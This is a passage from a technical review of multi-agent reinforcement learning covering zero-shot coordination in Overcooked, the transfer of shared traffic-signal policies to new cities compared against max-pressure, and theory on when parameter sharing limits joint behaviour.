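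Their redesigned game, OvercookedV2, hides the recipe from one of the cooks, so they have to communicate. Varied starting situations were not enough there. In one kitchen, where the cooks must work out a code during play, policies scored 137 in self-play and −12 in cross-play. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (2026), however, language models wrote policies as programs and refined them by running them in the game. These programs coordinated with unseen partners, even on tasks where a code has to emerge during play.

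### Cross-Environment Cooperation

The button game suggests that a wide range of situations can sometimes make up for a lack of varied partners. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, tested this on a large scale. Their method, Cross-Environment Cooperation or CEC, trains one policy to play both roles in a stream of generated environments:

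```
J(π) = E_(m ~ p) [ S(π, π, m) ]
```

S(π₁, π₂, m) is the two players' common return in environment m. CEC combines full parameter sharing across agents with sharing across environments. Population methods instead fix m and vary the partner.

The environments in this family have the same rules and rewards and differ only in their starting state, which includes the positions of objects. A new kitchen is therefore a new region of one large state space. An unfamiliar partner also leads a policy into new states, so training in many kitchens could help it work with new partners.

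Jha and colleagues began with a game on a small grid, in which two players start on opposite sides and must each occupy a different goal square. Each receives 3 points per step while both goals are occupied, with a penalty of 1 point every step. In the fixed version, both players are equally far from both goals, and self-play can settle on "red goes up, blue goes down" in one run and the opposite in another. CEC trained on random starting and goal positions that excluded the fixed version.

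The researchers compared CEC with an ideal player that adapts perfectly to either convention. That player loses 1 point in each of the first three steps and gains 2 points in each of the remaining 97, for a total of 191 out of a possible 200, or 0.955. CEC scored 0.931 with new partners on the fixed version. It did better than ordinary self-play and fictitious co-play (FCP), which trains a policy with a population of partners saved at several stages of their learning. On 100 new arrangements of the board, CEC kept its high score, while FCP failed.

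Random positions probably help by removing many arbitrary choices. If red is one step from the left goal and four from the right, and blue is two steps from each, sending red left fills both goals after two steps, while sending it right takes four. Across many such boards, distance is a more useful guide than a habit of going up. Some positions are still tied, and a player then has to watch what its partner does. This may be why versions of CEC without a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next, failed to earn positive rewards in this game.

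For Overcooked, Jha and colleagues wrote a generator that can produce about 1.16 × 10¹⁷ kitchens:

1. It takes the walls of one of the five standard kitchens and removes everything else.
2. It puts at least one onion pile, dish pile, pot and serving point within reach of the cooks, then adds more on the remaining walls.
3. It places the cooks, on opposite sides if a wall divides the kitchen.
4. It rotates half of the kitchens by 90 degrees and pads them all to the same size.
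5. It discards any kitchen whose objects match those of a test kitchen.

CEC and the baselines each trained for 3 billion steps. The baselines trained on each standard kitchen separately. They were FCP, ordinary self-play and E3T, which trains with a partner whose actions are partly random. CEC never trained on the standard kitchens, but it had the best average cross-play score on them. On 100 further generated kitchens, FCP and E3T scored zero, while CEC generalised.

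The zeros mean less than they seem to, because training on a single kitchen does not reward learning anything that carries over to others. The test kitchens also closely resembled CEC's training kitchens, because the generator took walls from all five standard floor plans. The experiment therefore measures the gap between sampled and unseen kitchens from one generated family, and a kitchen with a new floor plan would be a harder test.

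Results with human partners are mixed. Eighty participants each played in one of two standard kitchens, partnered with each trained policy in random order. CEC scored significantly higher than FCP but lower than E3T, which had trained on those kitchens. Participants nevertheless rated CEC as the more cooperative partner, and it collided with them less often. Jha and colleagues suggest that CEC's readiness to adapt lowers its score when the person plays badly.

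After fine-tuning for 100 million more steps on a single standard kitchen, CEC did better with new partners in that kitchen but worse on the 100 generated kitchens.

### The game or the team

CEC's players are copies of one another. LeRoy and Kolb (2025), in *IPPO Learns the Game, Not the Team*, asked whether independent learners also overfit to their partners. In their game, two drones chase moving targets, and two observers can reveal targets that the drones cannot see. They compared three ways of training with proximal policy optimisation. In the shared version, the drones used one network and the observers another. In the independent version, IPPO, each agent had its own network. In the rotating version, each agent trained with teammates that used a changing mix of learning algorithms.

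In the test with unfamiliar partners, a policy trained in advance with a different algorithm, a form of Q-learning, replaced one agent in each episode. The table gives the average reward, with the standard deviation in brackets.

| Training | Usual teammates | With an unfamiliar teammate |
|---|---|---|
| Shared networks | −4 (25) | 6 (36) |
| Independent networks | 125 (142) | 129 (154) |
| Rotating teammates | 153 (157) | 175 (180) |

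The independent learners did no worse with the newcomer. LeRoy and Kolb argue that non-stationarity helped them, since partners that keep changing during training make it hard to rely on any one habit. This is plausible, but the experiment did not include partners that did not change. Replacing one agent out of four is also an easier test than forming a team of strangers.

They conclude that rotating the teammates brought no significant benefit, because the standard deviations are large and overlap. This doesn't settle the matter, because the uncertainty of an average depends on the number of episodes as well as their spread. If each average came from 100 episodes, the 45-point advantage would be about 1.9 standard errors. With 1,000 episodes it would be about 6, although differences between training runs would add uncertainty.

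The result for shared networks is little evidence about conventions. LeRoy and Kolb attribute the networks' poor score with a new teammate partly to "mirrored teammates", with which an agent can easily develop private habits. But the shared networks also scored about zero with their usual teammates. They had not learned the task, so they had no working convention for a new teammate to break.

### Varied situations without new environments

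Generating environments requires access to the simulator and a way to produce solvable variants. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, obtain varied behaviour in one environment by changing the reward. Their method, State-Blocked Coordination or SBC, picks a set B of states and penalises the agents for entering them:

```
R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) − α · [1 if s′ is in B, otherwise 0]
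```

Each choice of blocked states B defines a new decision process with the same transitions but different rewards. For example, penalising the clockwise route through a kitchen gives agents a reason to learn the anticlockwise one. In practice, the penalty grows as agents get closer to a blocked state, which makes learning smoother.

SBC trains two policies together. The first receives B as an input and learns to handle many different sets, so one network represents many conventions. This is parameter sharing over a family of decision processes, used here to supply partners for the second policy. The second policy trains on the original reward, without seeing B. Half the time its partners are copies of itself, and half the time they are the first policy with some set B. Only the second policy plays in the tests.

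Blocking a vital state, such as the place where cooks pick up dishes, would produce useless partners. SBC therefore estimates how much blocking each state s would lower the expected return, ΔV(s), and samples states to block with probability proportional to exp(−β ΔV(s)). During training, β rises from 0 to 1. At β = 1, if blocking one state would lower the expected return by 3 more than blocking another, the first is about 20 times less likely to be blocked.

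In a game where four agents must reach four different goals, ordinary self-play scored 990 when paired with copies of itself and 77 with partners trained from other seeds. SBC scored 982 and 957, respectively. The next table gives cross-play scores in four of the standard Overcooked kitchens.

| Method | Training steps | Counter Circuit | Coordination Ring | Cramped Room | Forced Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
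| Self-play | 30 million | 32 | 41 | 187 | 10 |
| E3T | 30 million | 38 | 98 | 165 | 105 |
| FCP | 30 million | 107 | 166 | 227 | 140 |
| CEC | 3 billion | 52 | 175 | 219 | 81 |
| SBC | 30 million | 168 | 316 | 256 | 160 |

SBC performed best in every kitchen with a hundredth of CEC's training steps. Its score in Counter Circuit fell from 168 to 38 without the blocked partners and to 69 without the copies, so it needed both. It also scored highest in all five standard kitchens in a study with 40 people.

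The comparison favours SBC in some respects. Kang and colleagues tuned SBC's settings for each environment but used the official implementations of the other methods. SBC also trained on the kitchens used in the test, whereas CEC by design does not. SBC addresses unfamiliar partners in a familiar place, and nothing in the method gives reason to expect it to work in a new kitchen.

The table also weakens the case for training with varied environments in place of varied partners. CEC beat self-play in all four kitchens, but FCP beat CEC in three of them. In Jha and colleagues' experiments, CEC beat FCP on average. The two studies trained FCP for very different numbers of steps, which may explain some of the difference. The ranking of CEC and FCP evidently depends on such choices, but CEC beat self-play in both studies.

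### When new environments can replace new partners

The experiments suggest that training in varied environments can substitute for training with varied partners when new partners cause trouble mainly by creating unfamiliar situations, as in the button game. Varied environments also seem to help when the layout usually makes one division of labour better than the others, and when a policy can observe what its partner is doing in time to react.

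Varied environments help less when several solutions are equally good. Jha and colleagues made a version of the two-goal game in which players could choose either of two pairs of goals, so four joint strategies earned the reward. CEC's score with new partners on the fixed board fell from 0.931 to 0.404. This was still higher than FCP (0.251) and self-play (0.083), but environment variety no longer came close to solving the problem. Restricting the players' view in the original game lowered CEC's score to 0.74.

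Conventions with no basis in the environment are harder still. In Ni and colleagues' signalling game, the letter A could stand for either 1 or 2, and changing the room around Alice and Bob would not favour either meaning. A policy needs training with partners that use different codes, or a method of working out the code as it plays.

Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, found that CEC can leave conventions intact even in a simple visible task. Two players had to go to the same one of two goals and stay there. CEC coped well with new goal positions, but its score dropped when it met a new partner. With new partners and new positions together, it scored about half as much as the researchers' own method, CECP, which varies both:

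```
J(π) = E_(m ~ p, partner ~ P) [ S(π, partner, m) ]
```

CECP first trains several CEC policies separately and saves early, middle and late versions of each. It then trains a new policy alongside this fixed population P in generated environments. The CEC policies in P still had different conventions after learning in their training kitchens. In one Overcooked situation, some preferred to walk left with an onion and others preferred to put it in the pot.

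Jha and colleagues had earlier tried to vary both environments and partners by combining CEC with E3T's partly random partners, but the average score in the standard kitchens fell from 131 to 28. They suspected that the harder mixture needed larger networks and longer training. Zhang and colleagues instead used trained partners and also made the network predict the next state, which depends on what the partner does. Removing the prediction task clearly lowered cross-play scores. With both changes, their method, CECP, outperformed CEC in the standard kitchens and on 100 new ones. In a study with 73 people, it scored higher than CEC and the population methods, and participants rated it the most adaptable. CECP needs a lot of training, since six partners and a final policy each take 3 billion steps, or 21 billion in total.

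Training across both environments and partners also requires enough variety in each. The Overcooked Generalisation Challenge (Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2024) trains policies on generated kitchens and tests them with new partners in new kitchens. The policies generalised poorly, and Jha and colleagues point out that the generator can produce kitchens in which no team could succeed. *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) tests policies meant to adapt by using the history of their own play, without changing their weights. These policies failed with unseen teammates on altered layouts because the new layouts, though they looked much like the training ones, required a different division of roles. The policies had trained on very few layouts, so their failure is not evidence against training on thousands.

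Environment variety may work well for traffic signals. Neighbouring lights affect each other mainly through the cars they release, which detectors can measure, and they don't rely on private conventions. IG-RL's generalist matched the specialist in default traffic, which is consistent with this, but every light in that test ran the same weights. A cross-play test would put lights from two separate training runs in the same town and check whether delays increased.

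## Moving traffic-signal policies to new cities

Traffic control is a good test of how far the generalisation claim holds because several research groups have trained one signal policy on some road networks and run it on others without retraining. Parameter sharing makes this transfer possible, since one policy that reads local traffic can run every signal in a new city. If each of the original city's 45 signals had its own network, there would be no basis for choosing which network should run each new signal. It is still unclear whether the shared policy runs the new signals better than a rule that needs no training.

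### The max-pressure rule

The rule to beat is max-pressure, which Pravin Varaiya published in 2013. It gives green to the phase that would move the most traffic from crowded roads to emptier ones. Zhu and Tan (2026), in *Stability-Preserving Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneity-Aware Composite Max-Pressure Traffic Signal Control*, define the pressure of a movement a, meaning one permitted path through a crossing, as

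```
p_a = w_a − Σ_b r_b · w_b
```

Here w_a measures congestion on the approach, for example by counting the cars waiting to make movement a. The sum covers the movements b open to those cars at the next crossing, and r_b is the fraction of them that will make movement b. The score of a phase φ is

```
P_φ = Σ_(a in φ) p_a · d_a
```

where d_a is the rate at which cars can make movement a on green. At regular intervals the signal picks the phase with the highest score.

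Suppose 10 cars are waiting at light A to take the main road to B. At B, 8 cars are queuing to go straight on and 4 to turn, and three quarters of A's cars will go straight on there. The pressure at A is 10 − (0.75 × 8 + 0.25 × 4) = 3. On the side road 5 cars are waiting and the road beyond is empty, so its pressure is 5. If each road discharges a car every two seconds, the scores are 1.5 and 2.5, and the side road gets the green although its queue is half as long. If the main road had a second lane and discharged a car every second, its score would be 3 and it would get the green instead.

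The rule has no weights to train and works at a crossing of any shape. It also takes some account of the neighbouring light by considering the queues downstream. Under idealised assumptions, including roads that can hold queues of any length, it keeps queues from growing without limit whenever some signal plan could do so.

### Learned traffic models and learned phase choices

Devailly and colleagues did not compare IG-RL or its successor, MuJAM, with the max-pressure rule. They designed MuJAM to also transfer a model of how traffic moves and a joint choice of phases for the whole road network. It builds on MuZero, an algorithm that plans with a learned model of its environment. A graph network represents each lane as a vector. To simulate a candidate action, the software updates the connections between lanes directly, since the effect of a phase change on them is known. The graph network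 then predicts each lane's next vector, reward and long-run value, and the sum over all lanes scores the joint action.

A city has too many joint actions to evaluate them all, so MuJAM evaluates only a sample. A shared network gives every phase at every crossing a probability, and a search scores combinations drawn from these probabilities. The best combination becomes the network's training target. MuJAM also has a graph node for each phase, so unlike IG-RL it can choose any legal phase.

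In five repeated runs on random towns absent from training, MuJAM caused less delay than IG-RL, the greedy rule and a fixed timer. A version that planned for each intersection separately did worse than MuJAM. MuJAM also beat the same three baselines in Manhattan, but there it ran without planning, and each light acted only on its learned probabilities. The Manhattan result is therefore evidence that a policy trained by joint planning can transfer, but joint planning itself remains untested at that scale.

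TransferLight learns to score phases directly, without a traffic model, and again trains on random networks with random traffic. Its reward is a modified form of pressure that gives more weight to cars nearer the crossing. Ordinary pressure depends on the number of cars per metre before and after the crossing, so a car at the stop line counts as much as one at the far end of the lane. TransferLight instead adds up the logarithm of each car's distance from the crossing, as a fraction of the lane's length. A car a tenth of the way back contributes −2.3, and one nine tenths of the way back contributes −0.1.

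*TransferLight* tested its policy on road networks from two German cities that were absent from training. At a single crossing in Cologne, the policy performed about as well as max-pressure. Across eight Cologne crossings, it beat both max-pressure and CoLight, a controller trained on that network, but CoLight was a weak baseline because it lost control of some crossings. On 21 closely spaced crossings in Ingolstadt, the policy began to choose poor phases partway through the test, causing a jam that spread and never cleared.

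In an ablation on the eight Cologne crossings, the policy depended heavily on one input its designers had chosen, which records whether each phase permits, protects or forbids each movement. Removing it raised average travel time from 92 to 145 seconds, while removing any other tested input added about one second at most.

### From artificial grids to Jinan and Hangzhou

One set of weights may be too small to handle very different kinds of traffic well. In *CROSS*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attribute the poor transfer of earlier shared policies, including Unicorn, to this limit. Unicorn combines a description that suits all crossings with a learned description of the particular crossing, and trains neighbouring lights to cooperate, but it uses a single policy for every decision.

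CROSS adds a mixture of experts, which consists of six small sub-networks on top of the shared one. A separate module predicts how the traffic at a crossing will soon change and matches the prediction to six learned traffic patterns. A router then uses the result to activate two of the six experts. All crossings still share all the weights, but crossings with different traffic use different parts of them.

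CROSS, Unicorn and GESA were trained on three artificial networks, then tested without retraining on traffic data from Jinan (12 signals) and Hangzhou (16 signals). GESA is a shared policy that converts every crossing to a standard four-way layout. The table gives the average delay per completed trip in seconds. Its first row is for the hardest training network.

| Network | Fixed timer | Max-pressure | GESA | Unicorn | CROSS |
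|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5×5 grid (training) | 404 | 570 | 1,012 | 183 | 152 |
| Jinan 1 | 170 | 26 | 77 | 313 | 53 |
| Jinan 2 | 91 | 19 | 47 | 218 | 45 |
| Jinan 3 | 139 | 21 | 62 | 254 | 48 |
| Hangzhou 1 | 227 | 12 | 58 | 122 | 38 |
| Hangzhou 2 | 200 | 21 | 60 | 197 | 56 |

Max-pressure had the least delay on all five real-world datasets, and CROSS had two to three times as much. Total trip times differed by only 7% to 10%, because drivers spend most of a trip moving. Chen and colleagues acknowledge max-pressure's lead in their results but conclude that CROSS surpasses existing methods. In the new cities, it surpassed only the other learned controllers.

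Unicorn came second on the hardest training grid but did worse than a fixed timer on all three Jinan datasets. Chen and colleagues attribute this to its "one-size-fits-all" design. But GESA, which is also a single shared policy, did worst of all the controllers on two of the three training networks, then beat the fixed timer in both cities and came close to CROSS on two datasets. Overfitting to the training grids therefore explains Unicorn's failure better than a lack of experts does. Removing the experts from CROSS made it much worse, but Chen and colleagues tested this only on the training networks, so the result is not evidence that experts help a policy transfer.

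The experiment leaves it unclear why max-pressure beat CROSS in Jinan and Hangzhou. Cars arrive at the 5×5 grid in surges of up to 752 a minute, six times the average rate, while the real-world datasets never exceed 230 a minute. Max-pressure performed badly during the surges, so it may have won in the two cities partly because traffic there was smoother. The researchers also did not train any version of CROSS on the Chinese data, so the gap could come from the move to a new city or from a weakness that CROSS would have in such traffic even if trained on it.

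### Held-out Stuttgart

Braun's graph controller uses fixed code for more of the decision. The learned network gives each movement one score, and a table of legal phases determines which scores to add. If four movements score 1.2, 0.7, 0.6 and −0.4, a phase that opens the first two gets 1.9 and a phase that opens the last two gets 0.2. This sum has the same form as max-pressure, with a learned score in place of p_a · d_a.

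Braun tested three separately trained policies on 6×6 grids, larger than any grid in training, with six samples of traffic each. Trip completion was 3.5, 6.6 and 10.6 percentage points higher than under max-pressure at three rising levels of demand. The advantage depended on the kind of network, since max-pressure was the simple rule that gained on Braun's controller when he removed signals. A second policy, trained on smaller grids with signals at half the junctions, roughly matched max-pressure when 25% or 50% of junctions had signals. At 75%, it served 104 fewer cars an hour than max-pressure, with a 95% interval of about 41 either way.

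Braun trained one policy on Karlsruhe, Mannheim, Heidelberg and Freiburg, then tested it in Stuttgart. It served 4,216 cars an hour there, against 3,661 for a fixed timer, the best of the untrained methods by this measure. However, there was only one training run and three samples of traffic, and the policy's throughput had a standard deviation of 528 across those samples, about as large as its lead. Waiting cars also accumulated more delay than under the fixed timer, and the learned policy could act every 5 seconds while the rule-based methods acted every 10. In Mannheim, one of its training cities, the policy served fewer cars than a rule that only counts the cars waiting to enter the junction. The Stuttgart result is therefore weak evidence of how the policy would do in another new city.

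### Choosing among plans

In *SelectLight* (Luo, Tan and colleagues, 2026), each signal uses conventional optimisation and a traffic model to generate up to 25 legal plans for the next two minutes. The plans strike different balances between total delay, longest queue and number of stops. A single policy, shared by all signals, picks one plan. The signal carries out the first five seconds of that plan, then repeats the process.

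Transfer loss is the percentage by which queuing increases when a policy trained in another setting is used instead of one trained by the same method in the target setting. The first experiment transferred policies between three levels of demand in a simulated part of Lianyungang with 28 signals. SelectLight's transfer loss was between 0.18% and 3.48% in five of the six possible transfers, and 9.74% in the sixth, from normal demand to twice that level. On the same transfer, two policies that switch phases directly had losses of 26% and 67%. The one with the smaller loss also receives information from neighbouring signals.

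They then exchanged policies between Lianyungang and a 28-signal network in Jiading, a district of Shanghai. SelectLight's loss was 8.14% when moved from Lianyungang to Jiading and 2.72% in the other direction. The table gives the underlying queuing figures, in vehicle-seconds per crossing over an hour. The last three methods need no training.

| Method | Jiading, trained there | Jiading, trained in Lianyungang | Lianyungang, trained there | Lianyungang, trained in Jiading |
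|---|---|---|---|---|
| SelectLight | 10,256 | 11,088 | 9,720 | 9,984 |
| Direct switching | 11,357 | 13,182 | 11,683 | 15,107 |
| Direct switching with neighbours' information | 10,961 | 17,786 | 11,114 | 14,724 |
| Optimiser alone, minimising delay | 10,456 | – | 9,886 | – |
| Green extended while cars keep arriving | 12,508 | – | 12,533 | – |
| Max-pressure | 15,802 | – | 16,192 | – |

SelectLight transferred better than the two policies that switch phases directly, both of which did worse after transfer than the older method of extending a green light while cars keep arriving. Information from neighbouring intersections improved the direct policy when it was trained locally, but was associated with a 62% increase in queuing when the policy was moved to Jiading.

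However, the optimiser that minimises predicted delay, with no learning at all, also beat the transferred SelectLight policy in both networks. Queues under the transferred policy were 6% longer in Jiading and 1% longer in Lianyungang, so an engineer with no time to train on a new network would have done better to use the optimiser alone. When the policy was transferred to doubled demand within Lianyungang, its queues were 4% shorter than the optimiser's. Luo and colleagues tested each policy on eight samples of traffic but trained it only once, so a difference of 1% could easily be due to chance in training.

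Max-pressure ranked last in these networks before any policy was transferred to a new city, although it had ranked first in Jinan and Hangzhou. Here it acted every 15 seconds and the learned policies acted every 5, whereas all methods in the CROSS experiments held a green for 10 seconds. Comparisons with max-pressure therefore depend a good deal on how the researchers implemented it.

### Learning one number

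Zhu and Tan leave the policy a single decision. Their controller, Com-MP, runs two versions of max-pressure. One measures congestion by the cars that road detectors count, and the other by the time that connected vehicles, which transmit their positions, have spent on the road. Com-MP rescales each rule's phase scores so that the best phase gets 1 and the worst gets 0. It then mixes them with a weight α that a shared policy chooses at each signal from 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1:

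```
score of phase φ = (1 − α) · (queue score) + α · (travel-time score)
```

Suppose three phases have queue scores of 1, 0.6 and 0 and travel-time scores of 0, 0.7 and 1. With α = 0.25, the mixed scores are 0.75, 0.63 and 0.25, and the first phase wins. With α = 0.75, they are 0.25, 0.68 and 0.75, and the third phase wins. With α = 0.5, they are 0.5, 0.65 and 0.5, and the second phase wins, although it would not win under either rule alone.

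Zhu and Tan prove that average queues stay bounded however the policy sets α, as long as some permitted signal plan could handle the demand with a margin. In their mathematical model, a policy that transfers badly therefore cannot destabilise the network. The proof assumes that an occupied approach always lets some cars through if it gets green often enough, which rules out permanent gridlock. Bounded queues can still be long, so the theorem does not guarantee short delays.

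Zhu and Tan trained the policy on 45 signals in Qinzhou, where it cut average delay to 163 seconds, against 178 for the better of its two component rules and 175 for the best fixed mixture of the two. They then ran it without retraining on 28 signals in Lianyungang, with demand rising from 7,400 to 11,500 cars an hour. Over five matched samples of traffic, the average delays were 191.9 seconds for the queue rule, 172.2 for the travel-time rule, 167.4 for the transferred policy and 163.4 for a policy trained in Lianyungang. The transferred policy was 2.4% worse than the local one and 2.8% better than the better rule. Zhu and Tan did not test a fixed mixture in Lianyungang, but one with α = 0.75 had beaten both rules in Qinzhou, so some of the 2.8% may come from mixing the rules and not from what the policy learned.

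### Does a smaller learned part transfer better?

Judged by transfer loss, it seems to. Com-MP and SelectLight lost less than the policies that switch phases directly, and the comparison within *SelectLight* is a fair one, since all three learned methods had the same rewards, training algorithm and test traffic. But part of this pattern is arithmetic. A controller with nothing to learn has a transfer loss of zero, however bad it is. The more useful quantity is the share of learning's benefit that survives the move:

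```
share kept = (built-in rule − transferred policy) / (built-in rule − local policy)
```

Each term is the delay or queuing under that controller. A value of 1 means the whole benefit carried over, and a negative value means the built-in rule alone would have done better. Com-MP kept 54% of the benefit in Lianyungang, measured against the better of its two rules. SelectLight kept 32% when moved to doubled demand, measured against the optimiser that minimises delay. Its share was negative for both moves between networks, because the benefit of local training was only about 2% and the losses from moving were larger.

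So the controller with the smallest learned part transferred best between cities, but this ranking rests on one transfer of Com-MP and two of SelectLight. The other controllers in this section cannot be ranked with them because their papers give no results for a locally trained version. TransferLight also goes against the trend, since it learns the whole choice of phase and still beat max-pressure across eight crossings in Cologne.

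The evidence supports the modest claim that a shared policy trained on varied road networks can run on unfamiliar ones, where it often causes less delay than a fixed timer. Whether it also beats a good untrained method depends on the traffic, the road network and how carefully that method is set up. None of these tests separates the effect of sharing weights from that of training on varied data, because every learned controller that was moved to a new city shared its weights across signals.

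Replacing learned parts of a controller with built-in structure reduces retraining in a new city, but the controller then needs more measurements of that city before it can start, even if the transfer is called "zero-shot". SelectLight's traffic model needs the travel times between neighbouring detectors and the fraction of cars that turn at each crossing, and engineers must calibrate both for every new network. Max-pressure and Com-MP also need turning fractions.

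## When one policy cannot express the best joint behaviour

If the best joint behaviour requires two agents with the same observation to act differently, no setting of the shared weights produces it reliably, so more training cannot remove this limit. More varied training or a better design might, however, help a shared policy that does badly in a new city.

### A loss that grows with the number of agents

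*Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kuba, Chen and colleagues, 2021), which introduced HAPPO, gives an extreme example. An even number of agents each choose 0 or 1 once, without observing anything. The team gets a reward of 1 if the first half of the agents choose 0 and the second half choose 1, or the reverse, and 0 otherwise. Separate policies can get the reward of 1 if the first half always choose 0 and the second half always choose 1.

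Under full sharing, every agent chooses 0 with the same probability θ, independently of the others. Each winning pattern has n/2 zeros and n/2 ones, so the expected reward is

```
J(θ) = 2 · θ^(n/2) · (1 − θ)^(n/2) = 2 · [θ(1 − θ)]^(n/2)
```

The product θ(1 − θ) is largest at θ = 1/2, where it equals 1/4. The best shared policy therefore earns a fraction 2 · (1/4)^(n/2) = 2/2ⁿ of the optimum. This fraction is 1/2 for two agents, 1/8 for four and about 0.002 for ten.

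The loss is this large because only two of the 2ⁿ possible patterns earn a reward. If the team earned 1 for any even split, the best shared policy would still choose each action with probability 1/2, but it would succeed far more often.

| Agents | Best shared reward, two winning patterns | Best shared reward, any even split wins |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 0.375 |
| 10 | 0.002 | 0.246 |

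The agents also cannot react to one another. If two agents played repeatedly and remembered their past actions, they could share the rule "choose at random until our actions differ, then repeat your own last action". They would fail in one round on average before their actions differed, and then succeed in every later round because their different memories would give the shared policy different inputs.

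### The XOR game as a learning problem

Fu, Yu and colleagues (2022) study the two-agent case in *Revisiting Some Common Practices in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. They call it the XOR game, after the logical operation that is true when its two inputs differ. If the agents choose action 1 with probabilities p and q, the expected reward is p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). Its slope is 1 − 2q in p and 1 − 2p in q.

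With a shared policy, p and q are the same number α, and the average slope is 1 − 2α. The slope is positive when α is below 0.5 and negative when α is above it, so training settles at α = 0.5, where the reward is 0.5. The table shows two runs in which each update changes a probability by 0.1 times its slope.

| Updates | Shared α | Reward | Separate (p, q) | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.805 | 0.31 | 0.81, 0.80 | 0.31 |
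| 10 | 0.533 | 0.50 | 0.56, 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 0.504 | 0.50 | 0.70, 0.31 | 0.57 |
| 26 | 0.501 | 0.50 | 1.00, 0.00 | 1.00 |

Both separate agents first move towards a probability of a half, as the shared policy does. But the small gap between them grows by 20% with each update, until they choose opposite actions every time. The reward has the same saddle shape as in the earlier game with b = −1.5, where the separate learners moved apart without limit. Sharing prevented that failure, but in this game it keeps the agents from reaching the solution of choosing opposite actions.

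Two separate agents that start with exactly equal probabilities and follow exact gradients also get stuck at a half. In practice, random sampling makes their updates differ, and Fu and colleagues prove that separate policies trained with noisy gradients can learn an optimal solution.

Separate weights do not help every algorithm. In value decomposition, each agent has its own Q-function, and the best joint action must consist of each agent's individually best action. Fu and colleagues prove that this method cannot represent the XOR rewards, with or without shared weights. If either agent's Q-function ranks one action above the other, the method cannot treat both solutions as equally good. If both agents' Q-functions rank the two actions equally, all four joint actions tie.

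### Why changing one agent does not help

Once a shared policy has settled on choosing each of the two actions half the time, retraining only one of the two agents brings no gain. Its partner still chooses at random, so any choice succeeds half the time. Both agents have to change to do better. This is an instance of the equilibrium result that Emmons and colleagues proved for identical policies with a common reward.

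Emmons and colleagues also showed that, except in certain degenerate games, if a locally optimal shared policy is randomized, agents can improve on it through small joint changes that make their policies differ. They tested randomly generated games with two to five players and two to five actions. The best shared policy they found was randomized in 36% to 60% of these games, depending on the size of the game. In games where the highest rewards went to teams whose members all chose the same action, the best shared policy was always deterministic.

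The loss from sharing can also be negligible. In another of their examples, ten robots earn 1 if all choose action a, 1 + ε if exactly one chooses b and the other nine choose c, and 0 otherwise. Robots that share a policy and try for the higher reward do best by choosing b with probability 0.1 and c otherwise, which succeeds only 39% of the time. If ε is small, they should all choose a, and they earn only ε less than robots with separate policies could.

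### Rewards that favour specialists

In *When Is Diversity Rewarded in Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning?*, Amir, Bettini and Prorok (2025) derive conditions on the reward under which a team earns more when its agents behave differently than when they behave identically. In their model, each agent divides one unit of effort among several tasks. An inner function turns the agents' efforts on a task into a score, and an outer function combines the scores into the team's reward.

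Suppose four agents each divide one unit of effort among four goals, and the team's reward is the lowest of the four goals' scores. If a goal's score is the largest effort any one agent puts into it, the team earns 1 when each agent specialises in a different goal and 1/4 when every agent spreads its effort evenly. If the score is instead the average effort, the team earns 1/4 either way, so specialising has no advantage.

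Identical agents generally score lower than agents that can differ if a task's score rises when the same total effort comes from fewer agents, unless the identical agents' best plan is to put all their effort into one task. Identical agents lose nothing if concentrating effort in fewer agents never raises the score. These theorems concern a single decision, but they also predicted which rewards would favour separate networks in a simulated navigation task. That advantage disappeared when agents sharing a network could sense one another, because their observations then differed enough for them to act differently.

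### When sharing costs nothing

Chen, Li and Zhang (2022), in *Communication-Efficient Actor-Critic Methods for Homogeneous Markov Games*, identify a class of games in which sharing a policy loses nothing. A Markov game is homogeneous, in their definition, if it meets three conditions:

1. All agents have the same possible actions, and the state consists of one local state per agent, all of the same kind.
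2. If agents exchange their local states and their actions, the transition probabilities stay the same and the rewards are exchanged in the same way.
3. Each agent observes the whole state from its own point of view. If agents i and j exchange local states, j then observes exactly what i observed before.

The proof compares a state with the one that results when i and j exchange places. The new state is the same problem with the names swapped, so some optimal joint policy has j do in the new state what i did in the old one. Since j also observes what i observed, the optimal action depends only on the observation, and both agents can use a single policy.

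For example, two robots stand at positions 0 and 1 on a line and must cover landmarks at −1 and 2. Both can follow the rule "go to the landmark farther from your teammate". The robot at 0 then goes to −1 and the robot at 1 goes to 2. The robots can therefore share one policy if each can see where the other is.

The theorem also needs to assume that no two agents are ever in the same local state. The two-agent XOR game meets all three conditions if each agent has the same single local state, yet sharing halves the reward. Exchanging those agents changes nothing, so the shared policy receives no input that distinguishes them. Chen and colleagues suggest making the game of Kuba and colleagues homogeneous by giving each agent a unique local state, which is in effect an identity number.

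### Testing the conditions on an intersection and a team

Traffic lights A and B can both "keep" or "switch", so their actions match. Exchanging only their queues would change what happens next, because cars leaving A may go to B while cars leaving B go elsewhere. The local state must therefore include each crossing's layout and its place in the road network, so that exchanging complete local states is harmless. But each light sees only nearby traffic, which violates the condition on observations, so the theorem does not apply. The loss from sharing one policy may still be small where local information is enough to choose well.

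Suppose four identical cars arrive at the same moment from four directions at a crossing without signals. Each driver sees one car on the left, one on the right and one ahead. A shared deterministic policy that uses only this relative view will make either all four go or all four wait. A policy that also received each car's compass direction could let the car from the north go first. IG-RL leaves out compass directions, which helps it transfer to new layouts but also removes a way to break such ties.

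A team with distinct roles often fails the condition on exchanges. One of Chen and colleagues' examples is a navigation task with two equal groups of agents, in which the smaller agents move faster than the larger ones. If a fast agent and a slow one exchange positions and actions, each keeps its own speed, so they move differently from before. However, a designer can make speed part of the local state, so that the agents exchange speeds too and the condition holds. A shared policy can then assign roles based on the agents' speeds.

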